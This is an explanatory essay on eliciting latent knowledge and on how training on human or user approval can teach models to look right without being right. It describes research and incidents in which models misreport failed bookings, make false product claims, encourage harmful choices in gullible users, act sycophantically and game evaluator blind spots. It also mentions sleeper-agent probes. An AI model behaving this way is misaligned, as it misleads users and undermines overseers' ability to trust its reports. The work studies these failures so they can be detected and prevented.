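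The breaker answers that a reporter could learn to simulate a better viewer, one who checked all hundred flaws and so caught every trick a human operator could devise. A reporter that imitated this viewer would make no avoidable mistakes in training, but it would still miss an attack that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

AI assistants could teach people about transistors, and people could then label those attacks too. This helps only if people can learn all the relevant information the predictor uses and developers have the resources to teach them, which isn't guaranteed. For example, training a neural network to predict how proteins fold might take far less computation than training one that could also explain why they fold that way.

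### Penalties for the wrong kind of reporter

Other proposals keep the labels unchanged and penalise some property of the reporter. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, even a small penalty could determine which one training produces.

The builder might penalise complexity to rule out the human simulator, but this fails if the direct translator is more complicated. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, which has a fixed size. The translator only has to specify where the predictor represents the things people ask about, but this can become more complicated as the predictor grows. For example, if the predictor represents a room as the values of physical fields, a translator that counts the people in it must identify atoms from the fields, molecules from the atoms and bodies from the molecules. With enough such layers, the translator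 becomes more complicated than the simulator.

A penalty on computation time looks more promising. The direct translator can reuse the predictor's inferences about what is happening, while a human simulator has to infer it again from the video. The time saved can keep growing as the questions get harder, whereas the saving in complexity can't exceed the size of the human model.

However, the training questions must be hard for the simulator but not for the predictor. If a person's conclusions are easy to compute, the simulator needs a fixed amount of computation, while the translator has to read more of the predictor as it grows. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either. For example, neither a person nor the predictor can work out the contents of a well-encrypted message, so asking about them gives the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a clever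 set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they considered this one of the more hopeful directions.

A third penalty would apply to reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation. The translator could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out that the thief took the diamond, while the simulator would have to wait for the finished video. In the counterexample, a thief hacks the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera is hacked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain that it is. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is would finish sooner than an honest one.

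In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, which had published the problem, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals, with counterexamples to each. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the facts change but the video doesn't. A human simulator fails this test because it gives the same answers whenever it sees the same video. But a reporter could pass by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the facts without being any more accurate. To show that a model tracks outcomes, a test therefore has to check that the model's answers change in the right direction.

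### Truthful answers and honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the argument using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of cause and effect with separate kinds of node for chance events, decisions and the utility that training tries to maximise.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed (M₁, M₂ and M₃) and a question Q, and chooses an answer D. In the diagram, arrows run from the measurements and the question to D, because the AI has this information when it answers. Sunshine (Y) influences the measurements, so arrows run from Y to each of them. The developers can compare an answer about temperature with the report and reward the AI if the two match. But they have no measurement of sunshine, so there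 is no arrow from Y to the utility U.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, so that D = Y. It is honest if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most likely:

Pr_A(Y = D | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = y′ | what the AI observes), for every possible value y′

Pr_A stands for probabilities in the AI's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes, so he is honest but not truthful. Another has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly believes they took bribes, so he overrules them and disallows a good goal. He is also honest, but his error comes from his own model of the situation.

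Developers cannot see an AI's beliefs directly, so they can reward truthful answers but not honest ones. However, an AI rewarded for correct answers expects the most reward from giving the answer it considers most likely. By Theorem 4.1, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable AI with enough information has correct best guesses, so its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Evaluators can therefore give the AI an incentive to be honest if they can recognise the truth.

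Economists can make honesty the best strategy in other settings too. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best to bid what the object is worth to them. But this incentive depends on the auctioneer handing over the object every time. Developers want an AI to remain honest after training, when nobody will check its answers to users and no reward depends on them.

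### What the theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram as a node E, whose value is the evaluator's best guess at the right answer. The AI scores 1 if its answer matches E and 0 if it doesn't. An evaluation simulator is an AI that always gives the answer it expects from the evaluator. Human simulators are one kind, but the evaluator could also be a program or another model.

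The theorems concern robustly capable agents, which choose the best policy for their goal in every situation under consideration. Suppose the weather AI learns that the station's wind gauge has jammed at zero, and that its reward depends on the actual wind. A robustly capable agent would stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the AI observes, its best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth:

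argmax P(E = y | what the AI observes) ≠ argmax P(Y = y | what the AI observes)

Here argmax is the most probable value of y. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. This is because a robustly capable agent always does what earns the most reward on average, and when the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true, giving the evaluator's answer earns more.

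Random mistakes in feedback do little harm because an AI cannot learn to predict them, but a consistent blind spot makes dishonesty the AI's best policy. Suppose an AI judges whether code is correct, and an engineer grades its judgements. If the engineer misses a certain kind of bug 30% of the time, and the AI cannot predict when, its best policy is still to report the bug. If the engineer misses it 80% of the time, the AI does better by calling the code correct.

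The theorem applies to agents that do as well as possible, and real training may stop well short of that. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if training on 10,000 perfectly labelled examples would produce an honest reporter, developers could tolerate errors in significantly fewer than one label in 10,000. They also suggest penalising an answer only when people are confident that another is better, and training an AI critic to point out reasons for doubt. People would then decline to judge many of the cases they would have got wrong.

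Theorem 5.2 supposes that the evaluator is never wrong in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. For example, the engineer might label all the training programs correctly and later face code designed to hide its faults. In training, the same policies are optimal for two different goals. One is to give the most likely true answer, and the other is to give the answer the engineer would give. An agent that pursues the second goal everywhere will therefore be perfect in training, but it will call the deceptive code correct when the engineer would. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce this one.

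A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. The evaluation simulator is among the agents that do perfectly in training, so the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from this definition. If a strategy has no way to choose between agents that do equally well, the developers can't be certain that it will produce an honest agent. The theorem doesn't give the probability that training will produce a simulator.

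The result does not cover developers who have some basis for judging whether a model answers honestly or predicts the evaluator. They might examine the model's internal states, and Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. Or they might have good evidence that neural networks learn honest answers more readily than predictions of the evaluator. Their strategy would then not be indifferent between the two, even if they never looked inside the model and rewarded only its answers. According to the paper's abstract, the result covers all feedback-based strategies that depend only on behaviour, but this is true only if nothing is known about what such training tends to produce.

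The framework also assumes that the AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside the ontology mismatch that Wentworth and Demski worried about. The ambiguity in the negative result therefore arises even when the AI has exactly the concept the developers are asking about. The encouraging result about honesty and truthfulness depends on this assumption and, like Theorem 5.1, also requires that the AI's answers affect nothing but its reward. The second requirement is reasonable for a weather reporter, but not for an AI whose answers determine which plan people approve for the vault.

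### Which kind of answer is easier to learn?

Correct labels fit both a model that reports the truth and one that predicts the evaluator, so the result of training depends largely on which is easier for a neural network to learn. A language model already has much of a model of human reasoning, because it learned by predicting what people write. If it also represents whether a statement is true, it can give either kind of answer using what it has already learned. The argument from complexity then no longer counts against the human simulator, since it assumed that training would have to build a model of human reasoning from scratch.

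The same fact weakens the opposing argument, because a direct translator becomes very complicated only when the predictor's concepts are far from human ones, and a model that learned from human writing probably shares many human concepts. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that language models might do at least some of their thinking in quite alien ways, and might do more of it that way as they overtook people. Translation may therefore be more complicated for some subjects than for others, even within a single model.

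Some experimental evidence suggests that networks can learn the truth from imperfect labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) cites research showing that neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. It also discusses a 2023 study by Burns and others that trained strong language models on weaker models' answers. The strong models avoided some of their teachers' mistakes without ever seeing the correct answers, and did so more reliably if they were first trained on unlabeled text related to the task. This suggests that a concept that is already prominent in a model can be easier to learn than a teacher's misunderstandings of it.

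But the strong models copied other mistakes. Harris and colleagues give sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as an example of an error likely to persist. "Agree with the user" is a very simple rule, and if raters like agreement, it explains many of their ratings. Simplicity thus seems to favour learning the truth when evaluators' mistakes are irregular, but predicting the evaluator when the mistakes follow a simple pattern. The pattern in the vault example is about as simple as possible, since people believe the diamond is there whenever they see it.

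Nobody knows whether any method would work in every case. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that one exists at about 50%. The 2026 theorems do not refute his estimate, because many of the methods he had in mind, such as penalties on computation time, are meant to make training favor some models over others that fit the feedback equally well.

### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues try to influence how a model generalises by describing the evaluator in each training example. If the feedback comes from an evaluator who is easy to flatter, they state this in the prompt. After training, developers put the description of a much better evaluator in the prompt and hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want. The descriptions let the model learn how rewards depend on the evaluator, and it may then be able to work out what an ideal evaluator would reward.

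Their first experiment concerned political bias. They trained three versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on articles written from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. One version was trained with a correct description of each article's point of view, another with no descriptions, and a third with the descriptions in random order, to check whether the extra text alone made a difference. The researchers then tested all three on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair asking about one topic from opposite political sides, using the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training.

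Even-handedness was 49.8% for the model trained without descriptions, 49.4% for the one trained with shuffled descriptions and 64.8% for the one trained with correct descriptions, which also refused less often than the other two. But the original model, which was not trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0% when given the same instruction to be unbiased, although it also refused more. Training on the slanted articles therefore lowered the score by about 32 points, and correct descriptions recovered 15 of them. The grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, may have favoured the style of the training articles, which came from the closely related Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the control models learned from the same articles, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

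This is quite different from the diamond problem. "Unbiased" lies between the progressive and conservative labels that the model had already seen, so it could have reached the right behaviour by interpolating between them. The task also involved no hidden fact for the model to report.

The second experiment did involve facts, though very simple ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, another small open model, saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to judge whether it was correct. The simulated evaluator had a suggestibility score s, which set the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer. In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. At test time, the description in the prompt gave s as zero. The basic rewards were as follows.

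| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward if s = 1.5 | Reward if s = 0.5 | Reward if s = 0 (test label only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rate of false agreement was 47.9% for models trained without descriptions, 47.6% with shuffled descriptions and 21.6% with correct ones. Accuracy rose from 51.5% without descriptions to 73.8% with correct ones. These figures are averages over nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point. Of the nine runs with correct descriptions, six learned to respond strongly to the description, while three never lost the original model's sycophancy. If those three stayed near the original model's 47.4%, the other six must have averaged around 9%. The method therefore worked well in most runs, but a developer who trained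 a single model would have had a one in three chance of failure.

The rewards also made this an easier test than the vault. Whenever s was below 1, the model received more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it. If the values of s were spread evenly over their range, this was true in half the training examples. The model could learn from these that less suggestible evaluators reward the truth, and then only had to extend that pattern to a suggestibility of zero. Without descriptions, rejecting and accepting a wrong answer would have brought the same reward on average, so unsurprisingly the models trained that way did no better than before.

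The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the prize entries. Developers would collect judgements from a series of increasingly careful evaluators, label each judgement with the evaluator's place in the series, and ask the model for the judgement of an evaluator much further along. The Center objected that the simplest way to fit such data may be to model how the labelled judgements actually arose. A model that did this could behave badly when given a label that belonged to no real evaluator.

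In six of the nine arithmetic runs, the model handled an unfamiliar label sensibly, which suggests that the objection does not always hold. But the model could already add one-digit numbers, and some evaluators in training had rewarded it for saying when a sum was wrong. For the diamond, the description would have to refer to an evaluator who can recognise a perfect fake, even though every evaluator who saw such a fake in training believed it was real.

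## Have models trained on human approval learned to look right without being right?

Testing whether ordinary training produces models that look right without being right requires tasks where researchers know the correct answer and the people judging the model don't. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two such tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and found that RLHF made people approve of a model's answers more often, although the answers were hardly more correct. A later re-examination has undermined about half of the evidence for this result, which many people had cited as proof that standard training teaches models to mislead.

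### Judges in a hurry

The first task was reading comprehension, using a dataset called QuALITY. The model had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argue for its choice. The second task was programming, using a collection of coding problems called APPS. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which automatically check that a program gives the right output. A program counted as correct if it passed them all.

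The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, and the other on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. For the programming task, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they looked at how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest APPS tests. This rule's correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves.

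After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
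|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on QuALITY arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions cannot explain the increases of 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming. Carelessness is not a good explanation either, because the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. Nine of the ten students still made more mistakes on those programs, but with so few students, the average increase in mistakes was only just statistically significant.

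The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted wrong answers. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often contradictory or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent, and the invented quotations and statistics in them were more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, a student spotted the mistake in the original model's program by reading it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed every test the student wrote but failed nearly three quarters of the APPS tests.

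Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. These models gave more correct answers, and the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

They also tried to catch wrong answers with a probe on the model's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic had used a similar probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. Given one flawed and one sound program at random, that probe would rate the flawed one as more suspicious 99.3% of the time. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained with RLHF, possibly because the sleeper agent had learned to switch between two ways of writing code, which leaves a clear internal difference. If a model makes a mistake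 without representing it as a mistake, there may be no such difference for a probe to detect.

### What the reward model never saw

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) began as a plan by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll to build on the study. When they reran the reading experiment, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then read the original code and found that the policy had received only about the first 482 tokens of each story, and the reward models had received none of it. GPT-4o judged that the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to determine the answer for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

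This left RLHF little room to make the answers more correct. If the policy could work out 12% of the answers and had to guess the rest, its accuracy would be at most 56% (12% + 44%), unless the shortened text gave it hints. It started at about 52%. The reward model could not have detected an improvement anyway, because without the story it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The policy could still increase its reward by making its arguments sound better.

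Chandna and colleagues repeated the version of the experiment that used a general reward model, but gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. The original policy, Llama 2, couldn't take in such long texts, so they switched to the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before it answered, and marked for the reward model which quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from about 49% before reinforcement learning to more than 70% after it, and the reward rose too, so the effect reported in the original paper had disappeared.

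To see which change mattered, they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the data in which stories were missing or shortened. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full stories. The pattern they call reward hacking, in which reward rises while accuracy falls, was still absent. But a model could keep the same accuracy and become better at defending its wrong answers, which is closer to what Wen and colleagues claimed. Detecting that would have required human judges, and the re-examination did not repeat the human study.

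It didn't rerun the programming experiment either. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result. The programming result is now the stronger half of the evidence, because the policy could read most problems in full and a correct program would have earned the reward. But the reward depended on only two easy tests, which the researchers chose to imitate hurried evaluators, whereas a developer who had all 34 tests would use them all.

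Wen and colleagues reply that they deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision, and that they never instructed the policy to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They say that people with little time cannot check a long article, and that earlier studies of AI supervision also kept the text from the judge. They add that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, even if the leading laboratories can. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention the missing or shortened stories. They also point out that judges in one of the earlier studies could hear opposing arguments and had a tool that verified quotations.

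The reply is reasonable about the judge. Not having read the story is a realistic weakness in a judge, since the human evaluators had three minutes and reading a QuALITY passage at an ordinary pace takes perhaps 15. The reply is less convincing about the policy, because a policy that hasn't read the story either can give the right answer only by luck, whatever it has learned to aim for.

The two versions of the experiment show that when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine the truth, the policy can only learn to look right. With the full story, the policy can make a convincing argument by finding the right answer and quoting the passage that supports it. This fits the analysis by Lang and colleagues, because finding the right answer is often the easiest way to give a convincing one.

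### Feedback from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, had already helped demonstrate this in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users instead of paid raters. Companies get such ratings for free, but users also reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation, whereas a model usually has no information about a paid rater who reads its answer later.

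The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with ordinary safety training, and other language models played the users. In one experiment, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the error and tends to give a thumbs-down if the model mentions it. After a few rounds of training, the model told users the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it had never tried to book, or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea. This is very similar to the agent that hides a failed CUDA installation, and it is a case of deceptive inflation because the users believe something false.

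In another experiment, simulated users talked to the model as they might to a therapist and described a harmful desire, such as wanting to take drugs again. They liked encouragement, and the model learned to give it. Nothing in the replies was hidden from the users. The feedback was bad because it reflected what they wanted to hear and didn't account for how the advice would affect them later.

Not everyone would reward such advice, so the researchers also trained the model on a mix of "gameable" users, who gave good ratings to harmful encouragement, and users who did not. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In most runs, the descriptions of gameable users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the model could learn to target them without such hints.

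Such narrow targeting is hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Reading the model's written reasoning did not help much either, because the model nearly always defended harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully often helped. In the booking experiment, this stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter also judged conversations by how they looked, so training favoured harmful behaviour that it was less likely to detect.

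The users were simulated, and the results depend on how they behave. In one scenario, which the researchers call unrealistic, users who follow harmful advice have a good experience and then rate the model highly. They argue that the result still matters if only a few real users give similar ratings, because the model can identify those users. That is plausible, but a real product's model would also be trained on many other signals, which might outweigh a small group's ratings.

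### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw the effect user ratings can have in a real product when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

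OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT‑4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

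The checks before release failed for a related reason. If a model learns to please users, a test of whether users are pleased will make it look like an improvement. OpenAI had given the update to a small number of users, and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of other users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

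This is good evidence that a company can mistake approval for quality on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data, and OpenAI has published no experiment that separates the effects of these changes from those of the ratings. As in the therapy experiment, users saw the answers they rated. Some flattery is false, but some is praise that nobody could check, so the episode is not simply a case of users believing something false.

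Other companies' experience makes it more plausible that the ratings mattered. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained partly to predict and earn "Love" reactions from users. In a test with at least a million prompts for each version, moderate training of this kind raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and heavier training raised it by 28%. But the more heavily trained version began to end conversations unnecessarily.

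*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chatbots in production, suggests a possible explanation. Its developers found that users typically give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when they are saying thank you and good night. A reward model trained on those ratings learns to score farewells and flattery highly. It also learns to score long answers above clarifying questions, because users often skip rating the question and rate the answer that follows. Predicted user ratings agreed well with the developers' usual reward model in a small study, but they proved unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. The developers now use them only to help rank candidate answers.

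Users can also give high ratings to conversations that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of real conversations with Claude. Users tended, at least in the short term, to rate conversations that risked disempowering them favourably, and the pattern was the same across subjects. The study had no ratings of a better answer to the same person for comparison, and each rating applied to a whole conversation. It therefore shows what kind of conversation the ratings would reward, but not that any model has learned from them to behave this way.

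### Ratings before and after the consequences

After the rollback, OpenAI announced that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. People often learn later whether advice was good, so asking them later should give better feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with a shopping chatbot.

Each customer wants the cheapest of three products that meets a requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement is worth −1. Buying a suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and buying the other is worth 0.77.

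Unlike the policy in the original QuALITY experiment, this chatbot had access to the facts, apart from some features that the table left unspecified, so it could have learned to be right. But when Liang and colleagues trained it on ratings given straight after the conversation, it learned to make false claims. It told one customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. For a version based on Llama 2, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value of the purchases fell to −0.71.

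The researchers trained a second version on ratings given after the customer learned whether the product met the requirement. The ratings used in training came from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model that also simulated the customers and the outcomes. In each of ten scenarios, Llama and the majority of 30 people preferred the same one of two shops.

Two hundred people then used chatbots based on Llama 3, half with each kind of training. They rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

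| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company with only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbot's replies were written in advance, so the study was less realistic than real shopping. Still, the study is clearer evidence than the QuALITY result, because the chatbot had the information it needed and real people preferred the honest version once they knew what they had bought. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found that RLHF had made the same chatbots more indifferent to the truth. This extends the finding to other tests but doesn't replicate it with independently trained models.

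### Why simulated hindsight works, and what it misses

Training with real consequences would be slow and sometimes dangerous, since people would have to follow bad advice to find out that it was bad. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences and show them to the evaluator. In a simplified form, the values that the two kinds of feedback measure are

V_before = Σₛ b(s) U(s)

V_after = Σₛ w(s) U(s)

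Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K resolution, and U(s) is the value of what the customer bought if s is true. The customer's belief after the conversation is b(s), and w(s) is the probability the simulator gives s. The chatbot can change b by what it says, but it cannot change w if the simulator never reads the conversation. The conversation still affects what the customer buys, as it should.

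Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution. If the chatbot admits this, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. If it falsely says that the cheapest one does, the customer buys it and is 90% sure of having made the best choice. V_before is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so feedback given before the outcome rewards the false claim. A perfect simulator would show that the television lacks 8K, giving a value of −1. Even a simulator with a 20% chance of wrongly showing an 8K television would give 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, still worse than the 0 for admitting the truth.

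So a simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own underlying model to simulate outcomes, the true value of purchases was 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger simulator and −0.71 without hindsight. But a simulator does need some accuracy. In the example, one that was wrong more than half the time would reward the false claim, even though the chatbot had no influence over the simulator.

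They also prove that longer hindsight brings an evaluator's choices closer to those of someone who knows the whole future. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, later events can change the difference in value between two options by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But this covers only the error from stopping too early. The proof assumes that the evaluator correctly values whatever happens within those N steps, so it does not help with consequences that happen in time but stay out of sight.

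Lang and colleagues studied raters who don't know what the AI has already done. Liang and colleagues distinguish their own problem from this one, since their customers mainly fail to predict what will happen next. The two problems have much in common, because the evaluator hasn't seen the future either. In both, waiting reveals some of what the evaluator missed, as when a user whose flight was never booked finds out at the airport.

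Feedback given in hindsight can still miss a chatbot's errors, as one of the paper's examples shows. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at $770 and one at $950. A chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. It did have adjustable racks, so the customer was satisfied even in hindsight and never learned that the cheaper model had them too. In the human study, customers who bought nothing received no new information, so they could not have discovered that the chatbot had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

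In the shop, developers could fix this by showing evaluators the full table of products. The paper calls this oracle hindsight, and in simulation it made ratings track true value. Such a table exists only because the researchers built the shop. For a program with a security flaw that nobody has found, or a vault where a perfect fake has replaced the diamond, the simulator would have to represent the hidden fact and show it to the evaluator. If it only predicted what people would later see, the evaluator would see a program that seems to work and a diamond that seems to be in place.

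## How can an experiment separate tracking outcomes from tracking appearances?

Researchers can test whether a reward model responds to facts or appearances by changing one while holding the other fixed, then doing the reverse, and measuring how much the score changes each time. This test is needed because a rise in approval and a fall in accuracy during training show that something has gone wrong, but not what a particular reward model responds to.

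### Four kinds of case

Suppose an agent backs up a company's database every night. Raters read the agent's log, which shows either success or an error. The reward model receives the log and the result of a test restore, which shows whether the backup works. Raters never see that result. The log is usually right, but it sometimes shows success when the backup is corrupt, and a harmless warning sometimes makes a working backup look like a failure.

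Let R(y, a) be the reward model's average score, where y is 1 if the backup works and 0 if it is corrupt, and a is 1 if the log looks good and 0 if it looks bad. The outcome effect is the change in score when the facts change and the log does not, averaged over good and bad logs:

Outcome effect = ½[R(1,1) − R(0,1)] + ½[R(1,0) − R(0,0)]

The appearance effect is the change in score when the log changes and the facts do not, averaged over working and corrupt backups:

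Appearance effect = ½[R(1,1) − R(1,0)] + ½[R(0,1) − R(0,0)]

This example uses invented numbers. The log matches the facts on 980 of 1,000 nights. One reward model tracks only outcomes, another only appearances, and a third both.

| Backup | Log | Nights | Score, tracks outcomes | Score, tracks appearances | Score, responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Good | 490 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Works | Bad | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
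| Corrupt | Good | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Corrupt | Bad | 490 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If developers take any score above 0.55 to mean that the backup works, the model that tracks outcomes is right every night and the other two are right on 98% of nights. Developers could easily mistake that two-point gap for noise in the labels, and a random sample of 100 nights has a 13% chance of containing no disagreement. If they used the raters' verdicts as the answer key, they would get the ranking backwards, because the model that tracks appearances would score 100% and the one that tracks outcomes would score 98%.

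The two effects distinguish the models much better. For the model that responds to both, the outcome effect is 0.35 and the appearance effect is 0.45. Adding the two effects gives R(1,1) − R(0,0), and subtracting the appearance effect from the outcome effect gives R(1,0) − R(0,1). Cases where the log is right can therefore be used to measure only the sum of the two effects, no matter how many cases are tested. Measuring each effect separately also requires cases where the log is wrong.

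Mixed cases are rare in ordinary data, so researchers have to look for them or make them. In a test set with 250 nights of each kind, the model that tracks appearances would be right only half the time.

The two effects are averages, so they can still be misleading. For example, a reward model might use the test restore only when the log looks bad. It would give 1 to every night except those with a bad log and a corrupt backup, so both effects would be 0.5. But it would miss every corrupt backup with a good log, the case developers most need to catch. Developers should therefore look at the four scores as well as the two effects.

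### Why a reward model might ignore the facts

A reward model can show an outcome effect of zero because its input lacks information about the outcome, even if its target is right. For example, if developers removed the test restore from the input, the model would have to give two nights with identical logs the same score, whatever had happened to the database. The reward models that never received the QuALITY stories had much the same limitation.

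Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much this matters for AI judges. In one of their examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources didn't include this figure. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge also received the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

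They also tested three judges on a large collection of labelled texts. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it passes. Guessing scores 50%. The judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source material, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but every judge with sources scored far higher than any judge without them. A judge's general knowledge can partly make up for missing evidence, which may be why the scores without sources were a little better than chance.

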